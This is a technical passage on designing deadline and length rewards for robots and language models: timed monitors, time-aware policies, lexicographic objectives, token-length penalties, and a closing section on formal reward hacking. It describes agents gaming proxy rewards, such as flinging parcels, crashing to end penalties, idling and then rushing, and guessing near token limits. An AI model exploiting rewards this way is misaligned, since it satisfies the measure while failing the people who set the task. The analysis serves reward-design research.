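| Quantitative reward monitor | Only by ending the episode then or chaining "next" | Repeated payment after success |

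### What the propositions have to describe

A formal rule makes the reward easier to verify. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the number in a monitor's reward register always equals the degree to which the path so far satisfies the formula. Anyone can also check the 30 in a guard against the ward's timetable, which is much harder to do with a hand-tuned penalty per minute.

But the proofs take propositions such as "ward" and "unsafe" as given, so the designer still has to define "delivered" as proper completion. If it means only that the door sensor has registered a parcel, the robot that flings its parcel through the door fully satisfies the rule. Harm that no proposition covers doesn't affect the reward.

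How the designer measures a proposition also matters. Adalat and Belardinelli compared their graded monitors with true-or-false ones on 12 standard tasks, and the agent completed more of the task with the graded monitor in 11 of them. When swinging up a two-link arm, it completed 95% of the task with the graded monitor and 5% with the true-or-false one, but the difference was negligible in several grid worlds. On Frozen Lake, the true-or-false monitor did better. They say that straight-line distances often work poorly in grids because they ignore obstacles, and that the size of the gap depends entirely on how well the designer can define a graded measure. Hand-written rewards still did better than the monitors' graded rewards on nine of the 12 tasks.

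In one of these tasks, the agent has to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart at position 2. The paper defines the degree of "at the goal" as the cart's position divided by 2. As printed, this definition has no upper limit, so a cart that has rolled past the goal to 2.2 scores 1.1, more than one that is exactly in place. The paper's measure of task completion averages this number with the degree of balance, so unless the code caps the value, a cart that overshoots would score higher in evaluation as well as in training.

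## Controlling what the agent does with spare time

A timed rule rewards the agent for finishing the work by the deadline, however it spends the time before then. Suppose the hospital robot has 30 minutes for a trip down an empty corridor that takes 10 at full speed. It could drive gently for 25 minutes, or wait in the depot for 20 and then race to the ward with the parcel sliding about. If the parcel arrives undamaged, both trips earn the same on-time reward, so training does not favor the gentle one.

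In *Time-Aware Policy Learning for Adaptive and Punctual Robot Control*, Jia and Chen (2025) describe this pattern of stalling and then rushing as a common fault of trained robots. They wanted a robot arm that spreads its work over the time available.

When Jia and Chen slowed down an ordinary policy by inserting extra intermediate positions between its movements, the arm still knocked cubes aside, spilled beans and lost its grip on drawers. Careful pouring needs different movements from fast pouring, and an arm following a stretched-out movement reacts late when something slips.

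### A clock that can run slow

Jia and Chen first find out how fast the arm can do the task. The arm learns the task with an ordinary reward, then trains further with an earliest-finish reward, which is a reward for success multiplied by the time left over. They separate these stages because an agent that has to learn a hard task and hurry at the same time may learn to do neither. They then record the fast policy's average completion time, $t^{\min}$, and the most it moves the objects, $p^{\max}$. Training may not find the fastest possible policy, so $t^{\min}$ may be longer than the task requires.

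Next, the policy gets two more inputs. One is the remaining time, which the agent needs for the same reasons as with any deadline. The other is a *time ratio*, $tr$, between 0.2 and 1, which sets how fast the remaining time runs down. The clock starts at $t^{\min}$, and after each control step of $\Delta t$ seconds it becomes

$$T^{\text{left}}_{t+1} = T^{\text{left}}_t - \Delta t \cdot tr.$$

If the fast policy needs 3 seconds and $tr$ is 0.5, the clock runs at half speed and reaches zero after 6 seconds. In general, the scheduled duration is $t^{\min}/tr$, so one policy covers schedules from the fastest time to five times as long.

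Before training on these schedules, Jia and Chen have the new policy imitate the fast one (behaviour cloning). The new policy, which can also observe the clock, learns the fast policy's skills this way, such as sliding a cube while grasping it. They stop the cloning once the new policy performs within 5% of the fast one.

The last stage adds a penalty for missing the scheduled time. If the task ends at step $N$, the penalty is proportional to

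$$c^{\text{time}} = \left|\frac{T^{\text{left}}_N}{tr_N}\right|.$$

Suppose the arm finishes the 6-second schedule after 5 seconds. The clock has lost 2.5 of its 3 seconds, leaving 0.5. Dividing that by the ratio, which is also 0.5, gives 1, so the arm finished 1 real second early.

An operator can also change the ratio during a task. If the clock reads 1 second and the operator halves the ratio from 1 to 0.5, the reading stays at 1 and then falls half as fast. If the clock showed real seconds left instead, it would jump from 1 to 2. Training would not have included such jumps, because the ratio stays fixed within each episode.

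### A limit on how much the objects move

An arm could still be punctual by idling and then rushing. Jia and Chen therefore add up the speeds of all movable objects, leaving out the robot itself, and call the total $p_t$. The excess at each step is

$$c^{\text{inst}}_t = \max\left(p_t - p^{\max} \cdot tr,\; 0\right),$$

and training keeps the accumulated excess below a set threshold. With twice as much time, the objects may move only half as fast.

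A motionless arm satisfies this limit, so the limit discourages idling only indirectly. Suppose a cube has to travel 0.6 metres, and the fast policy moved it at up to 0.6 metres per second in a 3-second task. Under the tightest schedule, an arm that keeps to the limit has to spend at least one second moving the cube. With $tr = 0.2$, the schedule is 15 seconds and the cube may travel at only 0.12 metres per second, so the move takes at least five seconds. In both cases, the move takes at least a third of the schedule. The arm can idle for the rest, but it can't leave all the handling until the last moment.

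To test these two additions, Jia and Chen trained versions without them and gave each version twice the minimum time. With neither addition, the arm often idled and then handled the objects roughly. The punctuality penalty alone made it spend more time moving the objects and partly reduced the roughness. With both, it spent 62.2% more time moving the objects and still finished on schedule. However, time spent moving objects is an imperfect measure, since an arm that pushed a cube around pointlessly would also score well.

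They also replaced the limit with an ordinary penalty for object motion, trying five penalty sizes with three training runs each. With a large penalty, the arm avoided touching the objects, and with a small one, it handled them roughly. A size that worked for stacking cubes ruined training for pouring. The limit worked on all three tasks without this tuning.

### Trials with a robot arm

The three tasks were placing or stacking cubes, pouring beans from a cup, and opening a drawer by 35 centimetres. Jia and Chen trained a separate policy for each in simulation and then used it on a real arm without further training. They ran at least ten real trials and 2,000 simulated ones per condition.

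At the tightest schedule, the new policy placed a cube with the real arm in 3.25 seconds, compared with 6.24 for the ordinary policy. Pouring took 4.21 seconds instead of 6.34, and opening the drawer took 7.03 instead of 8.53. These are reductions of 18% to 48%. Most of this gain probably comes from the earliest-finish training, which the ordinary policy never had, so it is weak evidence that the clock itself helps.

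The simulated trials are better evidence because they cover the whole range of schedules. On average, the arm finished within 0.6 seconds of the scheduled time at every ratio, and it succeeded in more than 99% of trials at the tightest schedule.

Jia and Chen then made the real tasks harder and doubled the schedule. The ordinary policy had no way to use the extra time:

| Harder task | Successes, ordinary | Successes, time-aware | Peak noise, ordinary | Peak noise, time-aware |
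|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking real cubes | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Pouring 40 beans into a cup | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Drawer with 2 kg added | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The noise figures are fractions of the loudest level the microphone could record. Jia and Chen write that noise fell by over 90%, which is true for the cubes and the drawer, but it fell by only 27% for pouring. Each task had only ten trials, but the gaps in success for stacking and pouring are too large to be luck. A simulated test with bouncier cubes gave a similar result, with success rates of 99.2% for the time-aware policy and 15.3% for the ordinary one.

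More time didn't always help. At very low ratios, the arm poured so gently that some beans stayed in the cup. With a stiff drawer, the arm did worst at ratios between 0.3 and 0.7.

How the arm divides its time among phases also matters. For stacking, Jia and Chen gave 30% of a doubled schedule to approaching and carrying, and 70% to grasping and placing. By their formula, the clock runs at full speed during approaching and carrying and at about 0.29 of full speed during grasping and placing, for the required average of 0.5. In simulation, this disturbed the objects much less than a constant ratio did over the same total time. Training alone hadn't found the best use of the spare time, so a person who knew which phases were delicate could still improve on it.

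### When finishing early counts as a fault

Jia and Chen's penalty is a punctual objective, which suits tasks where somebody expects the result at a set moment. In one test, the arm had to hand an object to a small vehicle that arrived after 5 to 10 seconds. The time-aware arm succeeded in all ten trials, with an average error of 0.43 seconds. The ordinary arm succeeded in two, and with a 10-second schedule it consistently let go too early. When somebody pushed the object away as the gripper approached, the time-aware arm grasped it again and sped up. It succeeded in seven of ten of these trials, while the ordinary arm failed in all ten.

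For a plain deadline, it is wrong to penalize finishing early. A success earns 1,000 points and loses 100 for each second it is early or late. If the arm can open a drawer in 7 seconds and $tr = 0.2$, the scheduled time is 35 seconds. Opening the drawer safely in 7 seconds would incur a penalty of 2,800 points, although it was open well before anybody needed it. The arm may also risk failure to finish closer to the scheduled time. If failure earns nothing, a certain success one second early is worth 900 points, the same as a 90% chance of success at exactly the scheduled time.

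The punctual objective can also make an agent late more often. Suppose the hospital robot is waiting outside the ward, and the handover takes one, two or three minutes with equal probability. If it starts at minute 27, it always finishes by the deadline at minute 30, with an average error of one minute. If it starts at minute 28, the average error falls to 40 seconds, but it misses the deadline one time in three. The punctual objective therefore favours starting at minute 28, while the on-time objective favours starting by minute 27.

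A designer could penalise only lateness, by replacing the absolute value with $\max(-T^{\text{left}}_N/tr_N,\, 0)$, and keep the limit on object motion. The arm could then be gentle without having to use all the scheduled time. Jia and Chen did not test this version, so it isn't clear how much of their arm's careful behaviour depends on penalising early finishes.

### Ranking punctual arrival above care and energy

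Another approach is to rank the goals. The robot first maximises its chance of being on time, and only among policies that tie on that does it minimise energy use or rough handling. Suppose it has three plans:

| Plan | Chance of being on time, $P$ | Energy in Wh, $E$ | $P - 0.001E$ | $P - 0.01E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor at normal speed | 0.99 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Corridor at low speed | 0.99 | 30 | **0.96** | 0.69 |
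| Wait for a shared goods lift | 0.90 | 10 | 0.89 | **0.80** |

Under the ranking, the robot takes the corridor at low speed. It does the same under a weighted sum with a weight of 0.001 per watt-hour, but at any weight above 0.0045 it waits for the goods lift and is late on nine more trips in every hundred.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, showed how to compute a ranked policy in two passes. A dead end is a state from which the agent can't reach its goal, such as having run out of time. The first pass finds the highest chance of success from each state, $P^*(s)$, and discards every action that doesn't achieve it. The second pass finds the lowest-cost policy among the remaining actions. With a deadline, the first pass computes the highest chance of success when the state includes time. Hoshino and Nakahira obtain the same quantity from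 an ordinary sum of rewards.

Kolobov and colleagues count costs only on attempts that succeed, so in the second pass they multiply the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ by $P^*(s')/P^*(s)$. If an action is equally likely to lead to states with success chances of 0.9 and 0.3, the success chance before the move is 0.6, and the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

But this leaves out any energy used or damage done in failed attempts. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the costs of a failed attempt up to the point where success becomes impossible. Under that variant, a robot that is certain to be late is still not penalized for handling its parcel roughly. Kolobov and colleagues left out the costs of failed attempts because an agent stuck in a dead end may go on incurring costs forever. If the episode ends at the deadline $T$, this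 can't happen, so the designer can count all costs.

A weighted sum can give the same policy as the ranking if the penalty for failure is large enough. Kolobov and colleagues prove that any penalty above some threshold does this when the numbers of states and actions are finite. In their example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a failure penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, and with a smaller penalty the unreliable action has the lower expected cost. For the hospital plans, the threshold is about 222 Wh. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty in advance, but a value of 500 gave the right policy on all their test problems, and computing the policy this way was at least ten times faster than with the two-pass method.

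This guarantee doesn't carry over to continuous choices, for which *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) proves that no set of weights guarantees the ranked solution. Suppose a robot can pick any speed $v$ from 0 to 1, its chance of being on time is $1-(1-v)^2$, and its energy use is $v$. Ranking punctuality above energy gives $v = 1$. If energy use is instead subtracted with a weight $w$ of up to 2, the best speed is $1 - w/2$, which is below 1 for every positive weight. The loss may be too small to matter, though. At $w = 0.02$, the robot misses the deadline once in 10,000 trips.

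### Near ties and minimum success rates

Strict ranking can be wasteful because two estimated probabilities are rarely exactly equal. If one plan has a 99.01% chance of being on time and another has a 99.00% chance, the robot takes the first, however much energy it uses. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the agent treat actions as tied if their values for the first goal are within a tolerance of the best. The agent then chooses among the tied actions by the second goal.

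Their convergence proof requires the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest difference between any two action values, which a designer seldom knows. As printed, the condition rules out exact ties, the only cases in which the second goal should matter. They presumably meant the smallest nonzero difference. Losses can also add up over a trip. With a tolerance of one percentage point at each of 30 decisions, the robot may lose up to 30 points in total. To keep the total loss below one point, the tolerance has to be about a thirtieth of a point per decision.

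A designer can instead set a minimum chance of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises cost wherever some policy can reach the required probability, and otherwise raises the probability first. It extends So and colleagues' cost-minimising approach to random systems. With a minimum of 95%, the hospital robot takes the corridor at low speed, but with 90% it waits for the goods lift. Skalse and colleagues point out that ranking doesn't require the designer to know in advance what level is achievable. Thresholds can also be harder to learn with. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier methods for ranked goals as heuristics without guarantees, some of which may never reach the goal.

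Jia and Chen also use a limit, but they apply it to object motion instead of punctuality. The arm must first keep the object's motion within the limit, and only then maximise success and punctuality. These goals shouldn't often conflict at the tightest schedule, since the limit comes from the fast policy's own movements. But if an object slips late in a long schedule, the limit could keep the arm from hurrying unless an operator raises the ratio.

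Secondary goals can also bring back idling if they have a different discount factor from the main one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) calls this the "Procrastinator's Peril". Suppose each minute of work earns a robot 1 point with $\gamma = 0.9$, and each minute of rest earns 1.5 points that count only in the present minute. Working forever is worth 10. Resting once and then working is worth $1.5 + 9 = 10.5$, so the robot rests. If it replans every minute, it faces the same comparison each time and rests forever, which was worth only 1.5 at the start.

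In their final stage, Jia and Chen set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 for success and punctuality, but to 0.99 per step for excess object motion. At 20 steps per second, rough handling five seconds from now counts about 37% as much as rough handling now. This gives the arm a slight incentive to put off the rough part of a task, which the motion limit was meant to prevent. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 for excess motion as well would remove that incentive.

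## Token limits as deadlines in training language models

Engineers usually measure a language model's deadlines in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that the model produces one at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and each full response is an episode. A reasoning model writes a *chain of thought*, often thousands of tokens long, before giving its final answer. Engineers cap the length of the response, so the model has to reach its answer within that limit. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the model is trained on the on-time objective, with tokens in place of minutes.

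Engineers often add a length reward because every token uses computing power that somebody pays for. That is a better reason than the hospital robot's designer had for penalizing each minute. But a length reward may shorten answers more than the engineers intended and make fewer of them correct.

### Three forms of length reward

Kimi k1.5 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, observed that answers grew much longer during training and added a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same question. The model writes several answers to each question, and answer $i$, with length $n_i$, gets the score

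$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct answer earns $\lambda_i$, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer earns $\min(0, \lambda_i)$, so it gains nothing by being short but loses up to 0.5 by being long. The team multiplies this by a weight, which the formula leaves open, and adds it to the reward for correctness. This is an earliest-finish objective.

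Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, describe an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus a penalty that starts only near the limit. With a limit of $L$ tokens and a margin of $M$ tokens before it, the penalty for an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$\begin{cases} 0 & n \le L - M \\ (L - M - n)/M & L - M < n \le L \\ -1 & n > L. \end{cases}$$

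In their experiments, $L$ was 20,480 and $M$ was 4,096. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens therefore lost nothing for length, and an answer of 18,432 tokens lost half a point. This is the on-time objective with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the desired length $n^*$ into the prompt and trained two variants. The first, L1-Exact, has a punctual objective:

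$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003.$$

The second, L1-Max, treats $n^*$ as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\bigl(\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\bigr),$$

where "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Despite the word "maximum", this curve isn't flat up to the limit. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns only 0.5. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, which Aggarwal and Welleck state only for the first variant, the reward keeps rising until the answer is 1,667 tokens under the limit.

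To compare the formulas, suppose a group contains answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Let the Kimi weight be 0.2, let DAPO's margin run from 3,000 to 3,750 tokens, and let $n^*$ be 3,000:

| Answer | Kimi k1.5 | DAPO | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

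Kimi k1.5 and L1-Max reward shorter answers. DAPO does so only within the margin below its length limit. L1-Exact penalises a correct answer for being shorter than requested. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 200 tokens would earn −0.14 under L1-Exact, less than a wrong answer of the requested length.

Rewarding brevity can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the model would be right 95% of the time after 3,000 tokens and 50% of the time after 1,000. Under L1-Max, the expected reward is 0.475 for the long answer and 0.5 for the short one, so the model should stop early, even though the long answer is within its limit. Under the Kimi formula with a weight of 0.2, a short answer that is right 75% of the time has a higher expected reward (0.825) than a long one that is right 90% of the time (0.80), as long as the group contains both short and long answers.

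Aggarwal and Welleck wanted L1-Max to save tokens without losing accuracy. Engineers at the Korean company Naver used both variants for the same purpose. They trained a model for about 300 steps with the exact reward and then for about 100 with the maximum one, "to greedily reduce the reasoning length when possible" (*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report*, 2025).

### When every answer is right, or every answer is wrong

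A small charge per token may seem safe, but the usual training method can magnify it. L1 and DAPO build on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

The model then becomes more likely to produce answers with a positive $A_i$ and less likely to produce the others. If every answer is correct and each token costs $c$, then $r_i = 1 - c\,n_i$ and

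$$A_i = -\frac{n_i - \bar n}{\sigma_n}.$$

The penalty $c$ cancels out, so on a question that the model always gets right, a tiny penalty pushes it towards shorter answers as hard as a large one. Correctness matters again once some answers become so short that they are wrong.

Yu and colleagues avoid this by discarding every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong. The Kimi Team's method subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the weight keeps its effect. But its length score does not depend on the absolute size of the difference in length. Two correct answers of 10,000 and 10,100 tokens earn 0.5 and −0.5, just as answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens would.

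Even when every answer to a question is wrong, the Kimi formula scores the shorter ones above the longest. The model may therefore learn to stop sooner on questions it can't yet solve. Similarly, the hospital robot crashed because that ended the per-minute penalty. The Kimi Team found that the length reward could slow early training, so they first trained without it and added it later at a constant weight.

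A short wrong answer can also make correct answers look long. *ShorterBetter* (2025) points out that Kimi's baseline is the shortest of all the answers, including wrong ones. Suppose a group has correct answers of 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, which earn 0.5 and −0.5. Adding a wrong answer of 100 tokens lowers the reward for the 2,000-token answer to −0.16. *ShorterBetter* uses the shortest correct answer as its baseline instead.

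### Accuracy and length in the original experiments

Training the Kimi Team's model to give shorter answers lowered its scores more on hard questions than on easy ones. The long-answer model scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and 96.2% on MATH-500, an easier set of problems. The team then trained a short-answer version with the length reward and a much lower maximum length. It scored 60.8% on AIME, about 17 points lower, using 3,272 tokens on average. On MATH-500 it scored 94.6%, less than 2 points lower. A version with even shorter answers scored 88.2% on MATH-500. Because the team changed the reward and the maximum together, these figures don't show how much of the loss came from the reward.

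Aggarwal and Welleck used a better control. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a length reward under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and compared it with the same model trained under that limit without the reward. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than the control, mainly because of its results on AIME. L1-Max matched the control and often used fewer tokens than L1-Exact, sometimes only half as many. On four mathematics tests, with short answers averaging 720 to 758 tokens, L1-Max answered 46.2% of questions correctly and L1-Exact 41.2%.

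So the incentive to stop too early didn't visibly lower L1-Max's average accuracy. One possible reason is that Aggarwal and Welleck trained it with the maximum-length reward for only 120 steps, after 700 steps with the exact-length reward. Another is that they tested it mainly on mathematics, where the model had practised adjusting its reasoning to the available length.

On mathematics, the average length of L1-Exact's answers differed from the requested length by about 3%, but answers that were too long and too short cancel out in this figure. The root-mean-square error counts both, so it is more informative for a user with a strict limit. It was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%.

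### Answers cut off at the limit

A response that reaches the maximum length usually stops in the middle of the reasoning, with no final answer to check. The simplest option is to count it as a failure. Yu and colleagues object that this penalises sound reasoning only for its length, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid.

They first tried leaving cut-off answers out of the update, a method they call *overlong filtering*. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% to 36%. Another change raised it to 38%, and adding the soft penalty raised it to 41%. Further changes brought the full system to 50%. Since each figure includes all the earlier changes, the gain from the soft penalty might have been different if they had added it first.

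GRPO doesn't learn a value function, so it can't bootstrap at a training cut-off as the hospital robot could. The Kimi Team instead saves an unfinished answer and lets the model continue it in the next round of training. One long answer then doesn't hold up the rest, and the limit on each round doesn't act as a deadline. When training the short-answer version, the team set a low maximum length to penalise overlong answers, even if they might have been correct.

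Filtering out cut-off answers removes the deadline from the objective, because the model receives no penalty for exceeding it. *VL Norm* (2025) tested filtering and the soft penalty with a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering led to the longest answers and the soft penalty to the shortest, but neither improved results. The gains in DAPO may therefore depend on the task and on how often the model reaches the token limit.

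Some reward functions penalize running out of tokens more than answering wrongly. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an overlong one. With DAPO's soft penalty, a cut-off answer scores −2 and a short wrong one scores −1. A model near its token limit therefore scores better by guessing than by continuing to think. Guessing makes sense in a contest that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, but a wrong answer about a medicine may be worse than no answer.

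As with the robot's time limits, engineers should count a cut-off answer as a failure only if the same limit will apply after training.

### Hard questions and adaptive limits

Several later papers report that length rewards can hurt accuracy, especially on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested a penalty on the length of the whole answer, which shortened the reasoning by more than 56% on average but reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9%. A fixed penalty for every reasoning step badly reduced accuracy on AIME. The paper's own method, which varies the penalty between steps, cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens without reducing accuracy. The accuracy loss may therefore come more from penalising useful steps than from shortening the answer.

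The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes GRPO runs with length penalties in which accuracy collapsed early in training as answers got shorter. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) subtracted the group's average penalty from each answer's penalty so that a model could raise the group's total reward only by becoming more accurate, but the penalty could still shorten the model's reasoning at the expense of accuracy.

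Answer length may affect accuracy most on questions of medium difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sampled answers from three small models on two mathematics tests and grouped the questions by how often each model solved them. For questions with a success rate between 25% and 75%, accuracy peaked near the typical length of a correct answer. For easier and harder questions, length made little difference. These results suggest that limiting tokens is safe on easy questions and could reduce accuracy most on questions the model sometimes solves. They don't prove that writing too much causes mistakes, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

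One remedy is to reduce the penalty for harder questions. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a penalty that, like DAPO's, applies only near the limit. For correct answers, it multiplies the penalty by $s^k$, where $s$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct and $k$ is a constant. With $k=1$, a correct answer to a question that the model solves one time in ten gets a tenth of the usual penalty. An answer that hits the maximum without finishing always gets the full penalty, so the model can't benefit by using up its tokens.

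This adjustment partly corrects itself. If shorter reasoning starts to cause mistakes, $s$ falls and the pressure on correct answers weakens. The token limit stays the same, though, so the model still can't solve a question that needs more tokens. *LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, instead treats length as a constraint and lets the algorithm adjust the penalty during training.

### Limits measured in minutes

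A token limit stops resembling a deadline when the model uses tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time as

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_i \bigl(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where the first term is the time spent producing tokens in round $i$ and the second is the time spent waiting for a tool. At 50 tokens per second, 3,000 tokens take one minute. A command that starts a software test may need only 20 tokens, but the test may run for ten minutes. Under a token limit, an agent could run it dozens of times, while under a half-hour deadline it could run it at most three times. Even without tools, the same number of tokens takes longer on slower hardware.

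Ma and colleagues tested models of different sizes on text adventure games with artificial delays after each action. In one game with no delay and a budget of 50 to 120 seconds, a model with 8 billion parameters beat versions with 14 and 32 billion because it could make more moves. With delays of about 50 seconds, all the models had time for a similar number of moves, so the quality of each move mattered more, and the largest model did best in all four games.

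They also trained a model with a wall-clock reward. A late answer earns nothing, and an on-time but wrong answer earns a small fixed amount. A correct answer earns more, plus a bonus proportional to

$$U(t) = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T}\right), \qquad t \le T.$$

This bonus has the opposite flaw to L1-Max because it rewards the model for using more time. A correct answer at half the limit gets 71% of the bonus, so a model that has already found the answer would get a larger bonus by waiting.

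When Ma and colleagues allowed only 75% of the time that answers normally took, the trained 8-billion-parameter model kept to the limit more often than Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size:

| Test | On time, ordinary | On time, trained | Correct, ordinary | Correct, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30.0% | 53.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 36.0% |
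| MATH | 48.0% | 56.0% | 42.0% | 52.0% |

The trained model was still late on nearly half of the questions. It had also learned from about a million worked examples by a larger model with a timer, so the table doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

Elapsed time is also harder for a model to observe than token use. Everything a model has written is part of its input, so the state contains the number of tokens used, even if the model counts them badly. As with the robot, the state contains elapsed time only if the designer adds it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had language models negotiate under different limits. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. With a time limit, they often did much better if they were told the remaining time at each turn than if they were told only the total at the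 start.

Newer agents can check a clock themselves, but they differ widely in how they use it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for a "full" period, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task with three different periods:

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | More than 5% early | More than 5% late | Typical error factor |
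|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 |

When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol five times and Fable not quite twice. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, except on open-ended work. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requested lengths.

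This tests a punctual objective, so it doesn't show how often the agents would miss a deadline if a user asked them to finish *within* an hour. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same for nearly two thirds of tasks and improved for about a quarter. Among 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks with tools, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found 11 in which the agent was still doing productive work near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and gone to sleep until the time was up.

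In robotics, the time a model spends thinking can cause failure, because the surroundings keep changing while it produces tokens. *Roboclock* (2026) tested general-purpose models on timed robot tasks. When the test counted their response time, Gemini succeeded 8.2% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 3.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 1.0%. A token limit wouldn't reveal this problem, since a model can stay well within it and still respond after an object has moved.

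## When a deadline reward is exploited

An agent can sometimes earn a deadline reward without doing what the designer wanted, whether the deadline is measured in minutes or tokens. The reward may be higher for finishing early, or unfinished work may pass the test of completion. The agent may be able to alter the clock, or the reward may not depend on what happens after the deadline.

### Rewards that rank policies in opposite order

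Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a *proxy* reward, from which the agent learns, with the *true* reward, which scores what the designer wants. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected returns under the two. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

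$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The choice between the lift and the ramp to the hospital ward meets this definition. The proxy is mean travel time, with a reward of −1 per minute until the parcel arrives, and the true reward is the chance of arriving on time. The lift scores better under the proxy, at −20 compared with −25 for the ramp, but parcels arrive on time on 80% of trips by lift and on all trips by ramp.

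A tie under one of the rewards isn't enough. Suppose an on-time delivery earns 1 and each minute costs 0.01 until the episode ends:

| Plan | Expected return with the charge | Chance of being on time |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp at once | 0.750 | 1 |
| Wait five minutes, then ramp | 0.700 | 1 |
| Lift | 0.660 | 0.8 |
| Ramp at once on 98% of trips, lift on 2% | 0.748 | 0.996 |

Among the top three plans, the charge makes two equally punctual ones earn different rewards, but none of the three earns more than a more punctual one. The mixed plan, however, earns more than waiting does, even though it is late slightly more often.

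Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can nearly always be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Among all policies that choose actions from the current state, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the case of a constant reward.) An expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a small change in the policy's probabilities changes both returns only slightly. If two policies have the same true return but different proxy returns, a small change can therefore make the policy with the higher proxy return worse under the true reward while its proxy return stays higher.

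The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random. But for any finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. The penalty of 0.01 is such a proxy for the three unmixed plans. Correct potential-based shaping is safe on all policies because it doesn't change their ranking.

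Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is very strict. A hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Here, taking the ramp at once has the highest return in the table and is always on time, so an agent that learned the charged reward perfectly would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore reversals that lose less than some amount of true reward, and the mixed plan loses only 0.4 percentage points of punctuality. The theorem means that a designer can almost never get a guarantee from a proxy, but it gives no estimate of the damage to expect.

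### Which faults the usual methods can fix

Putting the remaining time into the state, using a reach-avoid value and shaping the reward correctly do little for three of the four faults:

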